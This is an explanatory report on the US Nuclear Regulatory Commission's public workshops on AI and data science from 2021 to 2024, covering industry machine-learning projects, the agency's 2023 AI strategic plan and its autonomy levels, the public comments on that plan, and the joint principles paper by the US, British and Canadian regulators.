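# The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Public Workshops on AI and Data Science

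## The NRC and its first three AI workshops, 2021

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses and inspects nuclear power plants and other civilian uses of nuclear material. Between June 2021 and March 2026 it held six public workshops and two half-day symposia on artificial intelligence (AI) and data science, and it scheduled a seventh workshop for September 15, 2026. At these meetings its staff hear from plant owners, reactor vendors, software firms, academics and foreign regulators.

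A company needs an NRC licence to build or run a reactor. It also needs the agency's approval for many later changes, such as raising a plant's power or inspecting a weld using a method other than the one the engineering code requires. Only laws, NRC regulations, licences and orders bind the company that holds the licence (the licensee). NRC guidance describes acceptable ways to comply but is not legally binding. A licensee might use AI in work that the NRC has to approve or inspect, and NRC staff might use it in their own approvals and inspections. The 2021 workshops covered both uses.

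Several other organisations appear throughout. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) does research funded mostly by electricity companies. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) is the industry's trade association. Plant operators review one another's performance through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The national laboratories, including Idaho, Oak Ridge, Argonne and Sandia, are research centres that contractors run for the US Department of Energy. They also do technical work for the NRC.

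Most of the AI at these meetings was machine learning, which means fitting a model to examples instead of writing rules by hand. To sort reports by severity, for example, a developer collects thousands of old reports that people have graded, and an algorithm adjusts the model's numbers until its grades match theirs. A neural network is one such model, made of layers of simple weighted sums. Natural language processing is the analysis of ordinary written text by computer. It is useful to nuclear plants because they keep decades of reports, work orders and letters that nobody has time to reread.

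### From an internal scan to public meetings

The NRC began looking into AI in fiscal year 2021 (October 2020 to September 2021). That year, according to the agency's 2023 *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, staff reviewed the NRC's own projects to see which ones counted as AI, asked the industry about its use of AI through a notice in the Federal Register (the government's official journal), and began the workshops.

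The NRC published the notice, *Role of Artificial Intelligence Tools in U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power Operations* (2021), on April 21, with 11 questions and a May 21 deadline for replies. It asked which tools plants were using or developing, where AI would help most and least, and whether the industry saw itself as an early adopter or a laggard. It also asked whether AI could make nuclear oversight more efficient, and what worried companies about storing plant data on outside networks. The NRC received twelve replies. Seven respondents answered every question, including the plant owners Florida Power & Light and Xcel Energy, the reactor developer X-energy, and NEI. Butler (2021) wrote *NEI Comments Regarding Role of Artificial Intelligence Tools* on behalf of NEI's members.

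The NRC's web page for the series, *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*, lists broader aims. The agency wanted to agree on terminology with the industry and find out what datasets each side had. It also hoped to find joint projects with other agencies, laboratories and companies, identify uses of AI where early investment would bring the most benefit, learn where it could share more of its own data, and exchange lessons from work under way.

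The NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2021) lists the August meeting as "Information with Q&A", and the NRC gave the November meeting the same label. The NRC's *Sixth Annual Artificial Intelligence Workshop* (2025), its notice for a later meeting, explains that people at such meetings may ask NRC staff questions and comment on the issues, but that the agency is "not actively soliciting comments towards regulatory decisions". The workshops were therefore not a place for deciding rules, and a comment made at one had a different standing from a letter placed in a public docket in answer to the April notice. Staff could still learn from such comments, and the NRC drew on the workshops for its 2023 plan.

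### June 29: terms and theory

The first workshop, "Introduction to AI", took place online on June 29, 2021. Theresa Lalain of the NRC's research office opened it. In *Opening Remarks*, Lalain (2021) reported over 250 registrations, with participants from the United States, Canada, Spain, France, the United Arab Emirates and Japan. She said the NRC was holding the meetings because the industry was already investigating and using AI, so the agency had to be able to understand and evaluate it.

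The morning was a short course in AI. Ronald Boring of Idaho National Laboratory contrasted older AI, which follows hand-written logic, with neural networks, which are better at recognising patterns. Mark Fuge of the University of Maryland built up a deep learning model step by step, using the lift of an aircraft wing as his example. Thurston Sexton of the National Institute of Standards and Technology covered language processing and, according to the day's slides (NRC, 2021), warned of three problems. Off-the-shelf language tools are trained on text very unlike a maintenance log, engineering teams often have too little data to train their own, and a model can score high on accuracy but still be useless when the events that matter are rare.

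EPRI had already run into the first of these problems. Karen Kim-Stevens presented a trial dictionary for text mining, tested on the subject of groundwater contamination. She gave the example of a report about a "drain cooler relief valve", which is one component, but which a general-purpose tool reads as a drain, a cooler and a relief valve. In EPRI's method, software first splits a report into words and punctuation, tags each word by part of speech, and labels items such as dates and quantities. It then uses the dictionary to look for phrases that match rules. EPRI arranged the dictionary's terms under headings such as components, work practices and corrective actions, and listed the variants of each term below it.

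Plant staff wrote "groundwater" in at least seven ways, including "gw" and "gnd water", and the entry for pits had to cover "moats" as well as the misspelling "motes". Algorithms found many of these variants, and a subject expert supplied others. The output was a count of the components mentioned in groundwater incident reports, plus a chart of tritium levels for one reactor type. Kim-Stevens presented it as a proof of concept and gave no figure for how often the extraction was right, so the work is better evidence that inconsistent wording is a problem than that the method solves it.

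Her colleague Nick Mohr worked on the NRC's records. When a plant wants to depart from the engineering code, it sends the NRC a relief request. The NRC keeps these letters in ADAMS, its public document library, where Mohr said they can be hard to find. His team started with about 45,000 relief requests, filtered them by code case and reactor type, removed duplicates, and was left with 118. Software then extracted reference numbers and dates from those documents to find the related letters, so an engineer could read a whole exchange in order.

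Paul Steiner of INPO said the organization was already running neural models on thousands of performance indicators to find patterns associated with good or poor assessments. This helps it monitor plants between peer reviews.

### August 18: projects under way

The second workshop, "Current Topics", was also online. Over 200 people from five countries registered, according to the NRC's *Workshop 2* (2021) slides. NRC staff showed their own projects in the morning. One was a program that routes incoming event notifications to the right technical reviewers, with 60% to 90% accuracy depending on the field. Another estimates how many staff hours a licensing review will need by finding past applications with similar wording.

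The most detailed results of the year came from Exelon, a large plant owner whose reactors passed to Constellation in 2022. Every plant runs a corrective action program, in which workers write up anything that seems wrong and a committee decides how serious it is and who should fix it. The program is also central to NRC oversight, because inspectors use it to judge whether a plant finds and fixes its own problems. Exelon, the engineering firm Jensen Hughes and Idaho National Laboratory wanted to automate part of the committee's sorting.

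Their software cut the text of each report into phrases of one, two and three words. It used past reports to calculate how much more likely each phrase was to appear in a serious report than in a minor one, and turned this into a confidence score for each text field. A neural network combined those scores with the yes-or-no boxes on the form (whether it was a nuclear safety issue, whether equipment had lost its function) to produce a probability that the report described a significant problem. Nobody would look further at reports below 50%. A system engineer would check those between 50% and 80%, and those above 80% would go to the committee.

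The difficulty was the one Sexton had described in June. Only 0.1 to 0.2% of the reports involved conditions adverse to quality, so a program that answered "no problem" every time would be 99.8% accurate. The team therefore measured two other things:

- the false negative rate, FN / (TP + FN), which is the share of real issues that the model misses
- the false discovery rate, FP / (TP + FP), which is the share of the model's alarms that are false

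Here TP, FP and FN stand for true positives, false positives and false negatives. On test data the neural network alone missed 6% of real issues, and 3% of its alarms were false. A version that combined several measures missed 2%, but 20% of its alarms were false. For every 100 real issues, the second version would miss 2 instead of 6 and raise roughly 25 false alarms instead of 3. Exelon preferred the second version because a miss can have regulatory consequences, while a false alarm takes a little of someone's time. That seems the right choice for a safety program. These results come from historical reports, though, and presumably measure agreement with the decisions of Exelon's own reviewers, including any mistakes.

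It was also unclear how well such a model would work on another utility's reports. Idaho researchers compared models from two utilities. The first utility's model scored 84% on its own reports and 77% on the second's, and the second utility's model scored 90% on its own and 75% on the first's. A combined model did slightly better than 85% on one set and 90% on the other, which supports pooling data across the industry.

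Exelon gave an update in November, according to the NRC's *Data Science and AI Regulatory Applications Workshop* (2021) slides. The company had about 409,000 reports from 2017 to 2021, of which about 1% described conditions that warranted more attention. It aimed to cut screening effort by 80 to 95%, though nobody had yet measured a saving, and planned a first pilot for early 2022. The software would attach an explanatory comment to each decision, and the same data would help the company prepare for NRC inspections by highlighting repeated failures and long-standing defects.

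The NRC paid Oak Ridge National Laboratory to survey the literature on machine learning for non-destructive examination. Plants must periodically examine their welds and other components this way, without cutting into them. In an ultrasonic examination, an inspector sends sound into the metal and reads the echoes for cracks. Companies are interested in machine learning because it could save time and money, and because they expect a shortage of qualified inspectors. The NRC expected requests to use it and wanted its staff to have a technical basis for judging them.

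Pradeep Ramuhalli reported that high detection rates with few false alarms are possible, and that most methods can probably reach them given suitable data. But the studies were hard to compare because they used different data and methods, and the survey team listed the test material as unknown for 38.7% of the papers. There was little evidence on whether a model would work on welds unlike those it was trained on, or on how much it would change the probability of finding a real flaw. Some researchers had enlarged small datasets by generating artificial variations, but it was unclear whether that helped. Ramuhalli's main recommendation was a common, public set of representative inspection data, without which the NRC would have had trouble comparing vendors' claims.

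The NRC was also developing its own algorithm. Nazila Tehrani presented a plan to automate the simulation of boiling water reactor cycles, a project whose later form is called BALTO. NRC staff check licensees' results by running their own accident calculations, with one code for heat and water flow (TRACE) and another for the nuclear reaction (PARCS). How an accident unfolds depends on how far each part of the fuel has burned, so the analyst first needs a believable history of where the fuel sat in the core, how operators placed the control rods and how fast the water flowed. Designing that history is laborious because the core has to deliver enough energy, keep its safety margins and avoid damaging the fuel, and these goals conflict.

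Tehrani's team wanted an algorithm that would adjust the fuel loading between cycles, and the control rods and water flow during them, until it reached an "equilibrium cycle", the pattern of a typical plant that has run on one fuel design for a long time. Staff could then study accidents with a generic model not tied to any particular licensing case. The team had candidate methods from the literature but no results. One was a neural network that picks loading patterns, which had taken about 10,000 simulations to train. Another was simulated annealing, a search that tries random changes and becomes steadily less likely to accept ones that make the result worse. It had needed about 100,000 simulator runs. The team did not yet know whether any of this was feasible, and traditional methods were the fallback.

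### November 9: research plans and language models

At the third workshop, "Future Focused Initiatives", Robert Tregoning described an NRC program for research needs at least three years away. Its new projects for fiscal year 2022 included machine learning to prioritize inspections and language tools to help review licensing documents. Idaho presented digital twins, which are computer models of physical machines kept up to date with sensor data. Rick Vilim of Argonne outlined a path to largely autonomous reactors, with AI for diagnosis, control and maintenance planning. Satyan Bhongale of X-energy argued for models that combine physical equations with data, because purely data-driven models are hard to trust outside the conditions covered by their training data.

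Nathan Shoman of Sandia reported on applying machine learning to materials accountancy, the bookkeeping used to show that no nuclear material has gone missing. At first it performed much worse than the conventional method because the instruments' systematic errors varied. Calibrating the detectors against one another improved its performance considerably, but Shoman still considered this use less promising than analyzing images or text.

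With hindsight, the most interesting talk was by Jerrold Vincent and Bradley Fox of NuclearN, a software company. Both had worked on data science at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona. They spoke about large language models, neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the older approach, which Exelon's phrase-counting resembled, people clean the text and pick out keywords, and a simple model learns from those. A large language model comes already trained, processes the whole passage, and needs only some adjustment for a particular job. Their example was a report of a technician who was operating a valve by hand and slipped on water from a leaking pipe. The individual words suggest a faulty valve or a leak, and only the full sentence shows that a person slipped.

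NuclearN was already using such models to screen corrective action reports and assign trend codes. Vincent and Fox expected that software would next draft whole steps of a work instruction, answer questions using a plant's safety analysis report, and summarise the day's issues. They claimed the models made 4.3 times fewer errors than older methods, but they took the figure from a public leaderboard for general English, so it is weak evidence of performance on nuclear text. Their forecasts have held up better. They told the workshop that the next generation of models would be about 200 times larger, that there was no sign yet of diminishing returns to size, and that models would become superhuman at a broad range of language tasks.

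In *Chair Hanson's Opening Remarks*, Hanson (2023) recalled that in 2021 "no one foresaw the explosion of interest" in these models. That may be fair about public interest, but attendees at his own agency's workshop had heard a fairly good forecast of the technology itself.

### What industry wanted from the regulator

All three workshops had a panel discussion. In November the panellists were James Slider of NEI, Thiago Seuaciuc-Osorio of EPRI, Curtis Smith of Idaho National Laboratory and Luis Betancourt of the NRC. The agency published slides but no transcript. The NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshop #3 Presentations* (2021) consists of eleven slide sets and a file that combines them. The evidence of what industry wanted therefore has to come from the speakers' slides and, above all, from the written replies to the April notice, which John Lane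 of the NRC summarised in August.

Respondents mostly wanted the NRC to use AI itself. They suggested automating some of the staff's review of plant documents, making ADAMS easier to search, and building fast approximate models to check the simulations licensees submit. EPRI's relief request project was consistent with these suggestions. Exelon proposed a data portal for inspections and a joint pilot with the agency.

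Lane's summary contains few, if any, requests for new rules. The closest came from companies considering a single, top-down AI strategy, which listed not knowing what the NRC would require as a drawback. They also worried about hackers, leaks of proprietary data, loss of control over exports, and early development costs for benefits that might never come. Very few tools were in service. Two, from Blue Wave AI Labs, predicted the behaviour of boiling water reactors, one by estimating how much moisture the steam would carry.

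Betancourt's slides, which give the regulator's view, list three matters for the future: guidance, explainable AI, and the difference between using AI to design a reactor and letting it control one. One current problem was finding out how licensees and applicants were using AI. He noted that the NRC's internal AI budget depended on what applications the industry came up with, while some of the companies were waiting to hear what the NRC would require.

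## How workshops and public comments shaped the strategic plan, 2022 to 2023

After the 2021 workshops, the NRC wrote a strategic plan for AI covering fiscal years 2023 to 2027. Staff published a draft in July 2022 and the final version in May 2023. There was no workshop in between, so comparing the two versions helps to distinguish the influence of the workshops from that of the public comments.

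### From the third workshop to a draft plan

Idaho National Laboratory had meanwhile written a technical report for the NRC, *Exploring Advanced Computational Tools and Techniques with Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (NUREG/CR-7294). In it, Ma, Bao and colleagues (2022) reviewed AI tools for operating plants and the data those tools could use, chiefly records of operating experience. They finished the report in September 2021, and the NRC published it in February 2022. They warned that plants lacked enough good data and that "black box" models, whose workings people cannot readily inspect, would have trouble meeting NRC requirements. A commenter later quoted this warning to the agency.

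On March 8, 2022, the NRC's annual Regulatory Information Conference included an online session on AI. In the NRC's transcript of the session, *Am I a Robot?* (2022), Luis Betancourt said he expected the industry to deploy AI that might need the agency's approval "in the next five years and beyond". Companies had asked for guidance on AI, such as a regulatory guide. Betancourt said staff needed to do research before they could write one, and that the research would depend on whether companies wanted AI for control or safety systems. He planned to hold another workshop that summer and finish the strategic plan by the fall, but both slipped to 2023.

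Gene Kelly of Constellation, the former Exelon business, told the same session that his company was not "even remotely" thinking about using AI to operate plant equipment. It was about to pilot the report-screening software described in 2021. For two years it had also used a simpler tool for the maintenance rule, an NRC regulation under which plants track whether maintenance keeps important equipment working. The tool flags reports of possible equipment failures and shows why it flagged them to an engineer, who decides whether a failure occurred.

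Kelly reported that the tool had missed no failures in two years, but he gave no count of false alarms. Engineers who monitor their own systems day to day are supposed to catch any failure the tool misses, so the reported figure depends on how thorough they are.

The NRC announced the draft plan on July 5, 2022, and asked for comments on its goals, the actions needed to reach them and the likely obstacles (NRC, 2022). On August 3 it held a two-hour online "Comment-Gathering" meeting (NRC, 2022). The agency transcribed what people said and later published replies, which it had not done for the 2021 workshops. The NRC counted 105 comments from the meeting and seven written submissions.

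### Five goals and a scale of autonomy

The plan's first goal is to make the NRC ready for regulatory decisions about AI. Staff are to work out whether the agency's guides, inspection procedures or rules need changing, and then write whatever is missing. The other four goals support that one:

- Goal 2 creates a steering committee of senior managers and an internal "community of practice", so that offices across the agency prepare together.
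- Goal 3 builds partnerships with industry, other federal agencies and foreign regulators, to find out what companies intend and what other regulators have learned.
- Goal 4 recruits and trains staff who can evaluate AI.
- Goal 5 has staff try AI tools on problems of their own, so they learn how developers test models and where existing rules might cause difficulty.

If a company asks to use a neural network to read ultrasonic scans of welds, goal 3 should mean that NRC staff expected the request, and goal 2 should mean that the right offices are already talking to one another. Goals 4 and 5 should mean that someone at the NRC can question the test data, perhaps after building a similar model.

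The plan also has a scale of autonomy. The NRC calls the levels "notional" and expects that higher ones may need closer scrutiny.

| Level | Who makes the decision | Effect on plant safety, security or control |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI not used | No AI involved | Not applicable |
| 1: Insight | A person, with help from a machine | Would not affect it |
| 2: Collaboration | A person, who checks and carries out a machine's recommendations | Could affect it |
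| 3: Operation | A machine, under human supervision | Could affect it |
| 4: Fully autonomous | A machine, without human intervention | Could affect it |

The NRC distinguishes autonomy from automation. An automated system follows rules that people wrote in advance. A reactor protection system, for example, acts when a measurement such as pressure passes a fixed limit. In an autonomous system, an algorithm trained on data determines both when the system acts and what it does.

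The NRC did not assign particular products to levels, but its definitions suggest where some would fall. Constellation's maintenance tool probably belongs at level 1, because it sorts paperwork and engineers have other ways of finding failures. Someone who thought a missed report could affect safety would put it at level 2. A model that estimated the temperature inside the fuel and advised operators on what to do would clearly be at level 2.

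The third example comes from Dan Solitz, a member of the public, who asked at the August meeting whether the NRC had in mind software that would calculate how far the fuel had burned and withdraw control rods to compensate. Such software would be ordinary automation, at level 0, if it used a fixed formula. If it had learned from data when and how far to move the rods, it would be at level 3 with an operator supervising and at level 4 without one.

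### What the plan owes to the workshops

In explaining why it needed a plan, the NRC cites feedback from the 2021 workshops for one finding, that the industry was already investigating and developing AI and could start deploying it in the near future. The NRC then predicts, without naming a source, that licence applications involving AI may arrive "in the next few years". Both sentences predate the public comments because they were already in the draft, though the second said "five years" instead of "few years".

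The workshops support the first claim well, since Exelon's screening software was one of several projects presented. They support the prediction about licences less well, because much of what companies presented was software for sorting reports and planning work, which does not obviously need NRC approval. The workshops were also only one input, alongside the agency's other inquiries of 2021 and the report by Ma and colleagues.

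Goal 3 makes workshops a regular way for the NRC to keep in touch with companies and the public, alongside public meetings and formal agreements. The NRC was already using the 2021 workshops as a reference. When Solitz asked which uses of AI it was considering, the agency referred him to those workshops for "some indication" of where industry was heading. The reply appears in the *Draft Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan Comment Resolution Matrix*, which lists each comment beside the agency's response.

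The industry's most common request in 2021 was that the NRC use AI itself, but this had much less effect on the plan. The plan is mainly about reviewing AI that companies use, and it leaves the agency's own use largely to an appendix. Rob De La Espriella, a former NRC resident inspector, commented that AI could have helped inspectors get through "mountains of reports". He also worried that relying on it would weaken their critical thinking. The NRC agreed that such tools might help and said it did not intend them to replace human skills, but it did not change the plan in response.

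### Models that go out of date

The largest addition between draft and final plan was a list of 15 technical matters for the NRC to consider when it develops its approach to AI, which appears in the final plan as Table 2. The NRC had named eight in a sentence of the draft: explainability, trustworthiness, bias, robustness, ethics, security, risks and technical readiness. The final list drops technical readiness, changes "risks" to "risk analysis" and adds eight items:

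- testing, evaluation, verification and validation
- assurance processes
- model maintenance
- life cycle management
- domain adaptation, which means refitting a model to new conditions
- data drift, which means that incoming data gradually stop resembling the data used for training
- worsening performance once a model is in service
- the quality, quantity, applicability and uncertainty of data

The NRC's replies link this list to 26 of the 105 comments. Edward Chen, a member of the public, made 15 of them, Tyler Cody of the Virginia Tech National Security Institute made seven, and three companies made the other four. There were more comments than people asking for the change because the NRC divided each letter into separate comments and Cody made the same points at the meeting and in writing.

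Chen asked the NRC to imagine a highly accurate model that predicts the temperature at the centre of the fuel and helps operators make decisions. The physics of a reactor changes over its life, so training data can cover only some of the conditions under which the model will be used. The model may become less accurate slowly as the plant ages, or suddenly when workers replace fuel or a sensor deteriorates. Collecting data on every possible state would be impractical, and Chen argued that training a model to cover more situations tends to make it less accurate overall.

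Chen described three ways of dealing with this:

- **A locked model** never changes after training. Reviewers can examine it once and anticipate its behaviour, but Chen thought it was bound to become irrelevant as the plant changed.
- **A periodically updated model** stays fixed between releases. When conditions have changed enough, developers retrain it, test the new version against a benchmark and send it to the plant. The difficulty comes when two versions disagree and operators have to decide which to trust.
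- **A continuously learning model** adjusts itself while in use, within limits that its designers set. Chen called this "incredibly dangerous", because designers cannot foresee every way in which such a model might get around its limits or cause side effects.

Chen called continuous learning the conventional approach, but speakers at the March conference had treated it as a distant prospect. Kelly said Constellation was far from using models that change themselves. Benjamin Schumeg, who works on software quality for the US Army, preferred to lock a system after training so that the same inputs would give the same results. The periodically updated model seems the most practical of the three for a plant that will run for decades. The NRC would still have to decide how much a model can change before someone must review it again.

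Whichever type a plant used, Chen wanted software to check whether each new input resembled the training data. One measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the new set of readings, μ is the average of the training data, and Σ is a matrix recording how much each reading varies and how the readings vary together. For a single sensor, D is the number of standard deviations between the new reading and the average. With several sensors, D also detects unusual combinations of readings. If temperature and power normally rise together, a high temperature at low power gives a large D even when each reading is within its usual range. The software could then warn operators not to rely on the prediction.

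Chen said models that score above 90% in training typically lose 30 to 40% of their accuracy in real use. The comment gives no source for those figures, but Idaho's 2021 comparison of two utilities had also found a drop, though a smaller one, when a model was applied to another company's reports.

Cody raised a similar problem with testing. Developers usually set aside part of their data and test the finished model on it. Because the test data resemble the training data, a good score shows that the algorithm has learned its examples, but not that it will work under different conditions. For example, a technician who tightens a part could alter the data reaching the model without touching the software. Cody therefore wanted testing to continue throughout a model's life, and assurance to depend on how developers train, maintain and retire models as well as on how one version performs.

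The NRC accepted many of these topics but few of the specific proposals. It disagreed that every locked model becomes irrelevant. It declined to commit to a method for maintaining models or detecting unfamiliar data, saying both needed significant research. The final list has no definitions or acceptance criteria, so applicants could use it to learn what the NRC might ask about, but not what answers the agency would accept.

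### Disputes over timing, cost and wording

James Slider of NEI made 33 of the comments, more than anyone else. After talking to a cross-section of operating plants, NEI thought they were unlikely to submit applications involving AI within the plan's five years, though it called this highly uncertain. The plants first wanted experience with AI in business systems and equipment unrelated to safety, and had to digitise more of their data. Developers of new reactors might move sooner. NEI asked what the NRC would do differently if the first application from an operating plant were more than five years away.

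The NRC replied that its preparations did not depend on when an application arrived, and changed "five years" to "few years". It also said staff could already review applications involving AI. But Slider had told the August meeting that without clear guidance, companies were unlikely to attempt uses that needed NRC review. Betancourt had said in March that the agency needed to know more about the industry's plans before it could write guidance. Both positions were understandable, but together they could delay the first application for a long time.

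NEI suggested that the NRC do a "dry run", reviewing a test case as if it were a real application and reporting how much effort it took. This was probably NEI's most useful proposal, because companies would have learned what evidence the staff wanted before paying for a real review. The NRC put off the question of test cases until it carried out the plan.

Slider also complained that a review lasting one or two years would be too slow for a technology that changes so quickly, and that the cost might make a project uneconomic. NEI wanted the NRC to consider waiving fees until AI reviews became routine, and then setting a fixed price or a cap. The NRC replied that its reviews would not hold back companies that submitted high-quality applications. It said that the law requires it to recover approximately all of its annual budget through fees, apart from certain excluded activities, and that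 companies could request fee waivers case by case.

NEI did win some changes. In the draft, the NRC's vision was to "ensure" the safe and secure use of AI. NEI objected that the licensee ensures safety and the regulator checks that it does, and proposed "enable" instead. The final vision is to "allow for" safe and secure use "when appropriate", although "ensure" still appears elsewhere in the document. The draft also referred to short-, medium- and long-term actions without identifying any. When NEI asked what they were, the NRC deleted the reference.

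The table of replies omits at least one change to the plan. NEI thought the NRC was relying too much on pilot studies to work out how deeply to review AI. The NRC denied this and said it had changed nothing in response. It quoted a statement that it "is planning to investigate" working with industry on pilots that "may help" identify problems. But those phrases come from the final plan. The draft NEI had read said the NRC "will engage" the industry on pilots and that they "will help". The agency had softened the text, and NEI's reading of the draft was reasonable.

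Brian Golchert of Westinghouse, a reactor vendor, feared that the NRC would "what if us to death" by demanding one extra model or uncertainty study after another until AI was no longer worth using. He also asked whether a company must submit an algorithm used only to help design a component if engineers then test the finished component in the traditional way. He thought the test results should be enough. His argument is persuasive where tests cover all the conditions that matter, but less so for rare accidents that nobody can fully reproduce. The NRC added a mention of "design and operation" to the plan, confirming that the plan covered design, but postponed answering his question.

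Bradley Fox of NuclearN, the software company that had presented at the third workshop, objected to the word "could" in the autonomy levels. His company already had a product in use that he considered level 1. But he said that almost any plant software, even a search engine, arguably "could" affect safety, and that in his experience as an engineer, inspectors had interpreted the word in very different ways. NEI made the same objection. The NRC told Fox it agreed that clear guidance was useful and told NEI that it disagreed, but it kept "could" in both cases because it did not yet know which applications would need approval. It added a sentence saying that it would consider "multiple criteria" in deciding how closely to regulate each level, which did little to help companies tell level 1 from level 2.

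Ross Moore of Oklo, which develops small reactors, thought level 4 of the draft scale did not clearly distinguish AI from automation. A machine can run without human intervention by following fixed rules, and the NRC already regulates such systems. The NRC replied that level 4 covers only autonomy that comes from AI, pointed to its footnote on the difference and recorded no change. The draft scale started at level 1, but the final one has a level 0 for systems without AI. None of the 105 comments asked for this level, but it gives conventional automation a place on the scale, which partly meets Moore's objection.

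## The 2023 and 2024 workshops on autonomy levels and gaps in the rules

By early 2023 the NRC had chosen the subjects of its next two workshops. The first would cover terminology and how closely the agency should examine different kinds of AI, and the second would cover gaps in its rules. The workshops took place on September 19, 2023, and September 17, 2024, at the NRC's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland, and online.

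Hanson, who then chaired the Commission, told the 2023 meeting that over 250 people from nine countries had registered. He said the 2021 workshops had led to an addition on AI to the NRC's research agreement with EPRI and a joint project with the Canadian and British nuclear regulators. He also admitted using ChatGPT to write his speech.

### Eight characteristics of an AI system

Matt Dennis, a data scientist in the NRC's research office, gave the agency's main talk. *AI Characteristics for Regulatory Consideration* (Dennis, 2023) starts from the strategic plan's autonomy levels and proposes weighing seven other characteristics, each of them a range, alongside autonomy.

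| Characteristic | Question | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Safety significance | How much could the AI affect safety? | No effect on safety functions, up to serious consequences |
| Autonomy | How much does the AI do without people? | Automation without AI, up to complete control by AI |
| Security | Can others influence the AI? | Open access to the model, data and code, or complete isolation |
| Explainability | How well do people understand its workings? | A black box, or a clear view of what it does, how and why |
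| Model life cycle | How often do developers update it? | A locked model, up to continuous updating |
| Regulated activity | Does it support work that the NRC regulates? | Outside regulated work, or in support of it |
| Regulatory approval | What kind of requirement applies? | A level of performance, or a prescribed method |
| Maturity | Is this a common use of AI? | Novel, up to commonplace |

Treating safety significance separately helps with a weakness in the original scale, which combined who makes the decision with whether the decision could affect safety. A program that filed routine paperwork without supervision had no obvious place on that scale, because it would decide alone, as at level 4, but have no effect on the plant, as at level 1.

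The other characteristics help to distinguish systems at the same level. Suppose one neural network marks possible cracks in weld scans and another recommends control rod positions. If a person checks every output, both are at level 2. But the first raises a question about approval, because the engineering code prescribes methods for inspecting welds. The second raises a question about its life cycle, because it might need regular updates as the fuel burns.

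Dennis said the list was not exhaustive and that the NRC might use such characteristics in a "graded approach" to deciding how much review a system needs. He gave no weights or thresholds, so a company could use the list to describe its product but not to predict how the NRC would treat it. One of his last slides repeated, almost unchanged, the open questions Luis Betancourt had presented in November 2021.

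Two panels followed in the afternoon. The speakers on safety, security and explainability were Rick Kuhn of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, Ali Raz of George Mason University, Fan Zhang of Georgia Tech and Xu Wu of North Carolina State University. Constellation and Jensen Hughes, its partner on the report-screening software, joined the panel on applications, along with Westinghouse, the reactor developer TerraPower and the Utilities Service Alliance, a cooperative of plant owners. The NRC (2023) released slides from all these speakers except TerraPower.

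### Whether existing law is enough

The morning's panel of regulators discussed the more basic question of whether a nuclear regulator can handle AI under existing law. White (2023), an inspector at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gave the most direct answer in *Regulatory Perspectives on AI*. He thought it could, in applications where the risks are small enough to tolerate or other measures can manage them. The British system can work without a standard for a particular technology, provided the licensee can justify that its plant is safe and secure. A study commissioned by ONR found that this approach suited AI, but that guidance and the treatment of human factors (how people and machines work together) could be improved.

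White listed several ways of managing larger risks. The AI can make its decisions offline, conventional systems can limit the harm it does, and designers can add checks that detect its failures or build the surrounding system to contain them. He warned that relying solely on testing was "very unlikely to be an acceptable approach in the UK".

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) was also confident in its existing technology-neutral framework. In *Disruptive, Innovative and Emerging Technology and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission*, Lee (2023) described a study that the reactor company Candu Energy had delivered to the regulator that March. The study recommended assessing an AI system by how it interacts with its surroundings and how important its function is to safety. Lee also suggested an internal tool, "ChatCNSC", that would gather relevant documents for inspectors and licence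 application reviewers, who would still make the decisions.

France's situation was different because the European Union was drafting a new law, the AI Act. Ben-Mekki Ayadi and Eric Letang described the draft in *Key Aspects of the Upcoming European Regulation Regarding Technical Requirements* (2023) for IRSN, the French public body of experts on nuclear and radiological risks. Under the draft, a supplier of "high-risk" AI would have to show that the system met the law's requirements before putting it on the market. This category included autonomous systems in critical settings and AI in the safety components of some products.

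The supplier would also have to manage risks throughout the system's life, allow for foreseeable misuse and make sure people could supervise it effectively. Training data would have to be relevant, representative, error-free and complete. The data requirement looks hard to meet in a nuclear plant, where serious faults are rare and staff describe the same thing in many ways. IRSN expected the law to apply to plant operators who used high-risk AI in a safety demonstration or in systems that affect safety.

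In *Presentation to Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2023), Var Shankar of the non-profit Responsible AI Institute proposed certification based on self-assessment for low-risk systems, second-party review for medium-risk ones and an accredited independent audit for high-risk ones. But he acknowledged that it was often unclear whom an auditor should ask to verify a claim about a system, and that few companies were investing in certification. The NRC therefore could not have relied on such certificates in 2023.

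White's answer is persuasive on the law, but it leaves the licensee to work out what would count as adequate justification. American companies had been complaining about the same uncertainty since 2021.

### The three-country principles paper

The American, British and Canadian speakers were already writing a paper together. According to CNSC, ONR and NRC (2024), the three agencies began cooperating on new technologies in March 2022 and set up a working group on the AI paper that November. Its members were Lee, White and Dennis. At the fourth workshop, Lee expected the paper in early 2024, but it appeared in September, the same month as the fifth workshop.

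Lee and White wrote *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) with Dennis and with Daniel Finnigan of ONR. The working group was ten months old at the time of the fourth workshop, so that meeting gave the authors a public audience for work in progress. Hanson's claim that the cooperation grew out of the 2021 workshops fits the dates. Whether anyone in the 2023 audience influenced the text is harder to tell, because the acknowledgements mention only staff of the three agencies.

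Several ideas from the workshop did reach the paper. The authors reduced the NRC's autonomy levels to two groups and set them against the consequences of failure:

| | The AI informs or advises people | The AI acts, with or without supervision |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety or security** | Developers may have more flexibility | People have less time to step in, and someone must keep the model up to date |
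| **Failure could have a significant effect** | People can check the output first, but an error they miss could be serious | People may not have time to check, so the AI must work or a more robust system must make up for its failure |

A tool that helps engineers design or maintain safety systems would be at the bottom left, and an AI-optimised algorithm for controlling or protecting the reactor would be at the bottom right. The paper also gives an example of a system put in the wrong box because it seemed harmless, since it did not interact directly with a safety system. An AI analyses maintenance data from the turbine, which is outside the reactor, and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often. Each shutdown can also shut down the reactor, so the reactor's protection systems have to act more often than they should.

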